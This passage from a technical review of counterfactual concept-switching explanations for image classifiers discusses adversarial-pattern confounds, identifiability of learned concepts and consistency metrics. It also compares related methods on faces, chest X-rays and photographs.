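An adversarial pattern is a small change to an image, often too faint for people to notice, that makes a classifier return a different class. Attackers can find such patterns by following the classifier's gradients while keeping the change small. Tran and colleagues train their decoder in a similar way. It learns from the classifier's gradients how to change the output, and the compactness rule penalizes large changes.

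By a rough calculation, the loss could be lower for a faint pattern than for a stroke. Suppose a switch brightens all 1,024 pixels by 0.02, about 5 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. With the weights for the letters, the compactness penalty is $50 \times 0.02 = 1.0$, compared with 1.8 for a 40-pixel stroke. The direction penalty is zero because every pixel gets brighter. If the reconstruction error is a sum of squared differences, the pattern adds at most about 0.4 to it. A switch that separates two equally common classes lowers the loss by far more, $50 \ln 2 \approx 35$.

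A uniform brightening would probably not fool a letter classifier, but a more elaborate pattern of the same strength might. The direction rule makes this harder. If turning the switch on darkened half of the pixels, the direction penalty alone would be 10, though that is still less than the reward.

This argument is based on the form of the loss, not on an experiment, and there are reasons to think the problem is limited. A switch has to work on many letters of different shapes and slants, whereas an attacker can fit a pattern to one image. The switch must also help reconstruct real letters. In the published pictures, the flips change visible strokes.

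But those pictures don't rule out a faint pattern that accompanies the stroke and helps change the classification. Xia and colleagues mention a related result from 2024, in which counterfactual models amplified other attributes after fine-tuning with attribute predictors. This shows that using a predictor to train a generator can change the images in unintended ways, although amplifying an attribute isn't the same as adding an adversarial pattern. Tran and colleagues don't report checking for either.

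It would be easy to run one on the decoded images:

1. Flip the switch and subtract the two decoded images.
2. Apply only the changes larger than, say, 0.1, and classify the result.
3. Apply only the smaller changes, and classify that result too.

If the large changes alone switch the classifier's output from E to F, removing the visible stroke is enough to explain the switch. If the small changes alone do so, the classifier is responding to something that the name "bottom stroke" doesn't describe. Erasing the stroke from the original image by hand would be another test, one that doesn't use the decoder.

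Another check uses a second classifier, trained on the same letters but from a different random start or with a different design. The generative model is trained with only the first classifier. If flipping its switches changes the first classifier's output 90% of the time but the second's only 20% of the time, the switches may depend on peculiarities of the first network.

Two classifiers can rely on different parts, and then a flip should affect only one of them. Adversarial patterns made for one network also sometimes fool others, so agreement between classifiers doesn't prove that the pattern is a real part. The test with large and small changes is therefore more direct, and the second classifier is most useful when that test gives an unclear result.

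An adversarial pattern would still be a but-for cause, since the classifier's output wouldn't have changed without it. Finding one might even be valuable to an engineer who wants to know how the network can fail. But it would be a mistake to tell a user that the network had recognised a stroke.

### Different parts in different training runs

Even if every flip changes one visible part, another training run may find different parts. Locatello and colleagues proved that this ambiguity is inherent in unsupervised learning. If several independent continuous factors underlie the images, there are infinitely many ways to mix them so that every new variable depends on every original factor, without changing the distribution of the images.

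Two independent standard normal variables, such as slant and width, give a simple example:

$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The new variables $u$ and $v$ are also independent and standard normal. A decoder that receives them can undo the mixing and produce exactly the same images. The images therefore can't show whether the "real" factors are slant and width or the two mixtures, but changing $u$ alone changes both slant and width.

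The theorem covers continuous factors with independent distributions, so it doesn't apply directly to the switches, which are binary and correlated. However, Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors, and the switches $s$ and $t$ from the earlier example show the same ambiguity for binary variables. The reward for mutual information can't remove this ambiguity.

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six settings for each method, seven datasets and 50 random starts for each combination. They scored how well each latent variable matched one true factor. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random start. A model with a poor setting and a good random start often scored higher than one with a good setting and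 a bad random start.

They also looked for ways to pick the good runs without knowing the true factors. The reconstruction error, the KL term and similar quantities were not reliably related to the scores. Settings chosen with one dataset and one score matched or beat a random choice only 54.9% of the time on a different dataset with a different score. A user who trains ten models and keeps the one with the lowest loss therefore has little reason to expect its parts to be the most readable of the ten.

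### When the parts are identifiable

Some assumptions do remove the ambiguity. Leemann and colleagues call a method identifiable if it provably recovers the true factors apart from their order and scale, and regard this as a minimum requirement for finding concepts. They compare four sets of conditions:

| Method | Assumption about the factors | Additional assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | The encoder stores them in perpendicular directions |
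| Independent component analysis | Independent, at most one normally distributed | None on how they change the image |
| Disjoint mechanisms | Any distribution | Each factor changes its own pixels |
| Independent mechanisms | Any distribution | The pixel changes are perpendicular, and their relative sizes differ between images |

All four assume that the encoder already stores the factors and that a linear transformation can separate them. The bottom row's condition on relative sizes excludes cases such as a sky split into "left sky" and "right sky". If the two halves always change the image equally strongly, a split into "upper sky" and "lower sky" would fit just as well.

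The two classical methods in the top rows can't be used for the letters because the strokes are correlated. The strokes nearly satisfy the condition of separate pixels, but the bottom and right strokes meet at a corner.

The best method also depends on whether the factors that vary across the images are correlated, which a user without labels can't easily tell. Leemann and colleagues searched for concepts inside a classifier trained on images of 3D shapes. When the factors were independent, independent component analysis scored 0.652 out of 1 and the rule of separate pixels scored 0.369. When two of the factors were strongly correlated, independent component analysis scored 0.409 and the rule of separate pixels did slightly better, at 0.435.

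### How Tran and colleagues measured consistency

Tran and colleagues noticed that different runs gave different concepts, and they measured the difference by comparing the runs' transition graphs. They put all the transition probabilities of each run into one list and calculated the cosine similarity between the lists of two runs. The similarity is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they have no transitions in common. Because the numbering of the switches is arbitrary, they tried every order and kept the highest similarity.

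They calculated the average similarity only for the best four of ten runs, so it covers six pairs of runs instead of 45. It shows whether successful runs agree, but not how often a run succeeds, which a user also needs to know. They report that the pixel rules raised the similarity, but give the values only in a plot.

As printed, the score has a further problem, because the lists include images that keep their class. Take single switches with ideal strokes, and assume that a flip to a pattern that matches no letter leaves the class unchanged:

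| Switches compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Bottom stroke and a switch that does nothing | 0.67 |
| Bottom stroke and middle stroke | 0.50 |
| Bottom stroke and the same stroke with "on" and "off" swapped | 0.33 |

The same part with its states reversed gets the lowest score of the three. This affects the comparison between runs with and without the pixel rules. Without the direction rule, turning a switch on may add its stroke in one run and remove it in another. The rule prevents this, so it can raise the similarity even if both sets of runs found the same strokes. The comparison would be fairer if it left out unchanged images and tried both meanings of each switch.

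Transition graphs also can't show whether two switches control the same part. A switch might turn E into F by removing the bottom stroke in one run and by adding a faint adversarial pattern in another, but both would produce the same arrow. A better method would also compare the changed pixels and count how many of all ten runs contain each part. A user would learn more from knowing, for example, that a bottom-stroke switch appeared in eight of ten runs than from an average similarity.

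A part that appears in only two runs could still be a real cause. One run might find a bird's beak and another the water behind it, and the classifier could use both. Flips within each run can test whether it does, and a user who combines the parts from several runs may get a fuller explanation than from any single run.

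## Switching concepts in colour, natural and medical images

Tran and colleagues tested their switches only on small images of light shapes on a black background. Other researchers have since changed concepts in colour photographs and X-rays, but each of their methods lacks an advantage of the original. Some need people to label the concepts, some have no on/off variables, and some require access to the classifier's inner layers.

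### Continuous concepts and a decision tree

*SurroCBM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same problem as Tran and colleagues, explaining a classifier with concepts that nobody has labelled. It also uses a VAE, but its concepts are continuous. It adds a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the classifier using rules people can read. The surrogate is a soft decision tree, which applies a series of tests to the concept values, and each test can give a probability instead of a plain yes or no. Several classifiers can share one set of concepts, and a learned mask determines which concepts each classifier's tree may use.

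They tested this on TripleMNIST, which has images of three handwritten digits side by side. Each digit was a 0, 1 or 5, and the model had six concepts. They explained four classifiers and measured how often each tree gave the same answer as its classifier:

| What the classifier returns | Concepts used | Nodes in the tree | Agreement | Agreement after training on generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
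| Left digit | 1 | 2 | 93.6% | 96.0% |
| Odd or even | 1 | 2 | 93.9% | 95.3% |
| Whether the middle and right digits match | 2 | 8 | 88.2% | 94.5% |
| Sum of the digits | 3 | 27 | 51.6% | 73.2% |

Pan and colleagues attribute the low agreement for the sum to its ten possible values. (They say they used nine three-digit numbers, which must be a mistake, because nine numbers can't have ten different sums. Three digits with three values each give 27 numbers.)

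To generate extra training images, they set the concepts that a tree uses, choose the others at random, decode an image and label it with the classifier. On real images, a tree can match the classifier by using a concept that merely occurs alongside the one that causes the classification. The random combinations probably also help by breaking up such correlations, as recolouring did for the bars of Goyal and colleagues.

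Pan and colleagues also reused the concepts for two classifiers that the model had not seen. They kept the concepts fixed and trained only a new mask and tree, which gave 92.0% and 67.0% agreement.

But a tree explains the classifier only where the two agree, whereas flipping a concept tests the classifier directly. Even after the extra training, the tree for the sum gave a different answer from the classifier for more than a quarter of the images.

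Continuous concepts also make the rules harder to read. As the concept for the right digit changes, the digit turns from 0 into 5 and then into 1, so no value of this concept means "absent". Each question in the tree for matching digits is about a weighted sum of two such values, which is much harder to understand than "does it have a middle stroke?"

Pan and colleagues list the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, which Tran and colleagues had used, among their data, but report results only for TripleMNIST. We therefore can't compare continuous concepts directly with switches.

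### Labelled switches for faces

For colour photographs, the method closest to switching concepts on and off is C-VCE, which Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) describe in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*. It represents a face as a list of zeros and ones for attributes such as "smiling" and "young". These attributes come from the labels of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, so the model doesn't discover them itself.

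C-VCE uses a diffusion model with a layer for the concepts inside it. To make someone smile, it works as follows:

1. Compress the photograph into a latent code and add some noise.
2. Predict the concepts from the noisy code, and replace the prediction with a list in which "smiling" is 1.
3. Remove a little of the noise, using the new list.
4. Find the regions that most affect the concept, let them change, and pull everything else back towards the original.
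5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the noise is gone, then decode the result.

Step 4 serves the same purpose as the pixel rules but works differently. It limits where the image may change but not whether pixels get brighter or darker, so it can be used on colour images.

A separate classifier found a smile in 97.9% of the photographs edited by C-VCE, compared with 99.8% for L-DVCE, an earlier method that steers a diffusion model with a classifier's gradients. But C-VCE changed the pixels 31% less on average, and a face detector failed on 2.4% of its results, compared with 3.8% for L-DVCE. C-VCE's pictures are also far more realistic than those a small VAE could produce.

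These percentages measure effectiveness, but not whether a smile affects another classifier's output, such as an estimate of age. We could test this by giving that classifier the photographs before and after the edit, as Tran and colleagues do with their reconstructions. This would need only the classifier's outputs.

C-VCE has a more serious problem with rare combinations. When Oueslati and colleagues tried to use it to add beards to women, the separate classifier detected a beard in only 1.3% of the results, compared with 74.8% for L-DVCE, though L-DVCE's images had visible artefacts. The researchers regard C-VCE's behaviour as a strength because it reflects the rarity of bearded women in CelebA.

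For an explanation, however, it can hide a cause. Suppose a classifier labels faces as male or female and relies heavily on beards. A user could test this by adding a beard to a woman's face. C-VCE would usually return a face without a beard, the classifier would still label it "female", and the user would wrongly conclude that beards don't matter. Users should first check that the attribute appeared, but here that would leave almost no images to test.

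Correlations in the data can also make one switch change several things, as with the clothing switch for "shoulder + body shape". When Oueslati and colleagues switched faces to "male", the model removed makeup but kept long hair, because some men in CelebA have long hair.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues require a generator that draws only naturally occurring combinations of attributes. Such a generator can't separate two attributes that always occur together, which is when we most need to intervene.

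### Grayscale images with a full background

Unlike the letter images, photographs of faces are in colour and have no blank background. Chest X-rays are grayscale, so any problems with them can't come from colour.

X-rays suit the direction rule better than photographs do in some respects. The rays pass through the body and the shadows of overlapping structures add up, so an object in front doesn't simply hide what is behind it. A nodule, a small lump in the lung, normally brightens its part of the image. But air that has leaked out around a lung darkens the image, so no single direction suits every disease. To remove a nodule, the decoder also has to draw the ribs and blood vessels that overlap it, whereas removing a stroke leaves only black.

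Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, tried to add and remove findings in two large collections of chest X-rays, NIH and CheXpert. With an autoencoder already trained to compress and reconstruct X-rays, they encoded 250 images with a finding and 250 without it. They fitted a linear classifier to separate the two groups of codes and used the direction perpendicular to its boundary as the concept vector. Adding this vector to the code of a patient's X-ray should exaggerate the finding, and subtracting it should reduce it.

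They marked the pixels that changed and compared them with boxes that show where the finding is. Their score is the area that the two have in common, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The comparison method, Latent Shift, changes the code by following the gradient of a classifier instead of a concept vector. These are the results for vectors averaged over several batches of NIH images:

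| Finding | Concept vector | Latent Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.363 | 0.286 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.050 | 0.143 |
| Mass | 0.064 | 0.141 |
| Collapsed lung tissue | 0.039 | 0.096 |
| Nodule | 0.0004 | 0.009 |

Maksudov and colleagues say that their method doesn't beat Latent Shift, but in their table it does for the enlarged heart. They suggest two reasons for the poor results on smaller findings. The heart is in about the same place in every X-ray, whereas a nodule can be anywhere in the lungs. A single vector also makes the same change to every patient's code, so the change can't be adjusted to where the finding is.

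The other reason is that the autoencoder doesn't redraw small details well enough. Training may not prevent this, as a rough calculation shows. If a nodule covers 0.1% of the image and differs from its surroundings by 0.2, leaving it out adds $0.001 \times 0.2^2 = 0.00004$ to the average squared error. An error of 0.01 in every pixel, which nobody would notice, adds 0.0001. Losing the whole nodule therefore adds less than half as much error as a slight change in brightness. Tran and colleagues' decoder would have the same difficulty, although their reward for changing the classifier's output might help it to keep a nodule that affects the output.

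Labels didn't make the vectors very stable either. For collapsed lung tissue, the cosine similarity averaged 0.27 between vectors from different batches of NIH images, and only 0.10, an angle of 84 degrees, between single NIH and CheXpert vectors. Even 0.10 is clearly more than for random vectors, whose similarities stayed within a few hundredths of zero. Averaging several vectors raised the similarity between the two collections to 0.41.

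The study also doesn't measure how a classifier's output changes. Its score measures whether the image changed where the disease is, which may not be the region the classifier uses. If a classifier relied on a hospital's mark in the corner, a correct explanation would identify the mark and score close to zero.

So small findings can be hard to switch on and off even in images without colour. But Maksudov and colleagues didn't use on/off variables or the pixel rules, so we don't know how well the original method would work on X-rays.

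### Switching concepts inside the classifier

One way to avoid a poor decoder is not to use one. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, change concepts inside the classifier. Partway through its calculation, an image classifier describes each patch of the image by a list of numbers, the patch embedding. They assume that each concept adds its own direction $s_i$ to this list, multiplied by the concept's strength $\alpha_i$. If we leave out noise and a constant, a patch with two concepts has the embedding

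$$x = \alpha_1 s_1 + \alpha_2 s_2$$

They learn a second direction for each concept, $w_i$, which measures its strength. A small example shows why one direction isn't enough. Let "road" have the direction $s_1 = (1, 0)$ and "building" the direction $s_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. A patch with road strength 2 and building strength 5 has the embedding $2s_1 + 5s_2 = (5, 4)$. We can measure the road without picking up the building by taking the dot product of the embedding with $w_1 = (1, -0.75)$, which gives $5 - 3 = 2$. Subtracting $2s_1$ removes the road and leaves the building's strength at 5. Moving along $w_1$ until the road was gone would also raise the building's strength to 6.2.

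The method finds these directions by grouping patches, without labels. To connect them to the classifier, Doumanoglou and colleagues move the patches to a point where every concept detector is undecided, and train the directions so that the classifier is as uncertain as possible there. This has a similar purpose to Tran and colleagues' reward for mutual information. The method needs labelled images only afterwards, to name each direction after the concept it matches best.

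The method was tested on five networks for colour images, including a ResNet18 trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places. For this ResNet18, 407 of 512 directions matched a labelled concept well enough to count as interpretable, although the threshold was low, at an overlap of 0.04. These directions covered 269 labels. On average, a detector was right 81% of the time when it indicated a concept, but it found only 20% of the patches that contained the concept. Using one such detector to remove a building would therefore probably leave most of the building in place.

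In one example, the network classified a photograph as a driveway with 69% confidence. Replacing "road" with "building" in the patch embeddings changed the answer to "apartment building", with 22% confidence. Replacing "building" with "airplane" instead gave "runway", at 57%. Each replacement is a paired flip, which switches one concept off and another on. We would also have to make each change alone to find out whether the answer "apartment building" depended on the road being absent or the building being present.

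The method can also give a concept's absence as a reason. For a photograph of a baseball field, the largest positive contributions came from "batter's box" and "baseball stadium", and from the absence of "train" and "forest road". This is close to a binary concept explanation, but the contribution of "train" changed sign after a correction for imperfect training, so it isn't reliable. Also, 165 of the 269 labels were themselves kinds of places, and explaining "baseball field" by its resemblance to "baseball stadium" gives little insight into a network that classifies places.

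Doumanoglou and colleagues' method thus still discovers concepts without labels and works with colour photographs, but the user must be able to read and change the network's internal values. The method produces no edited picture to look at, and the new embeddings may not correspond to any possible image. Concept strengths are also continuous, so switching a concept on or off means setting its strength to a value typical of patches with or without it.

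### Changing a region without naming a concept

Other methods for photographs search for a change that gives a particular class, without using a list of concepts. In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) use a heat map to choose the region that matters for the original class, then have a diffusion model redraw only that region. They explain one result by saying that with longer, fluffier fur, the cat would be a Persian cat instead of an Egyptian cat. This explanation has the same form as Tran and colleagues', but a person has to write it after comparing the pictures.

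*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach further. It mixes the photograph's latent code with noise in a 60:40 ratio, then turns the mixture back into an image in 20 steps. At each step, the generator's direction leads towards a natural image and the classifier's gradient leads towards the new class, and the two can partly oppose each other. If the cosine of the angle between them is −0.25, CLEAR keeps half of the opposing part of the gradient. At −0.5 or below, it keeps none of that part.

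When adding or removing smiles, CLEAR's compromise changed the classification in 99.6% of images and produced the most realistic images of the three approaches. Keeping the whole gradient changed the classification in 99.7% of images but made them less realistic, while removing the opposing part completely lowered the success rate to 95.6%.

A heat map for the new class determines which region may change, and CLEAR updates it at every step. At the end, CLEAR copies all pixels outside the region from the original photograph. This solves part of the reconstruction problem, because the decoder can't lose details there. Without the copying, the average squared error outside the region was 0.011. Zeng and colleagues point out that an error of zero only confirms that the copying worked, not that the method chose the right region or that the region's edges look natural.

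CLEAR changed the classification in 99.6% to 100% of images on each of the five tasks (smile, age and three pairs of animals). One pair was sorrel horses and zebras. Stripes would violate the direction rule, but CLEAR still turned horses into zebras and back with 99.9% success. RCSB, which edits pixels directly, produced more realistic images for this pair, scoring 8.0 on a measure of realism where lower is better, compared with 24.3 for CLEAR.

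A high success rate mainly shows that the search works, because the method follows the gradient of the same classifier that is later used to evaluate the result. The earlier checks for adversarial patterns, such as testing the edited image on a second classifier, would be useful here too. Even a natural-looking edit can change several features of the region at once, so it may not show which of them the classification depended on.

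### What each method keeps

| Method | What changes | Source of the concepts | Where the change happens | How the effect is measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | On/off parts | Learned without labels | Generator | Classifier's answer after a flip |
| Pan and colleagues | Continuous concepts | Learned without labels | Generator | Agreement between tree and classifier |
| Oueslati and colleagues | On/off attributes | Labels | Generator | Whether the attribute appears |
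| Maksudov and colleagues | Strength of a finding | Labels | Autoencoder's latent code | Overlap with boxes around the finding |
| Doumanoglou and colleagues | Strength of a concept | Learned without labels, named with labels | Classifier's last convolutional layer | Change in the classifier's output |
| Luu and colleagues; Zeng and colleagues | A region | No named concepts | Generator, within a region from a heat map | Classifier's answer after the edit |

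Which loss matters depends on the user. A company that must check its classifier for reliance on age or sex already has its list of concepts, so labelled switches may be enough. An engineer who owns the network can change its embeddings. Someone who has no list and can't access the network's internals has the hardest task and would benefit most from unlabelled switches.

None of these experiments tests the switches of Tran and colleagues on colour images, so whether they would work there remains open. It would help to test colour and background separately, with the same six letters and kinds of strokes. In one version, the letters could be red, green or blue on black. A red stroke on black raises the red value and lowers nothing, so the direction rule should work unchanged. In the other version, the letters could be medium grey on greyscale photographs, where the rule would penalise strokes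 that cover light areas. If the method succeeded on the coloured letters and failed on the grey ones, the blank background would matter more than the lack of colour.
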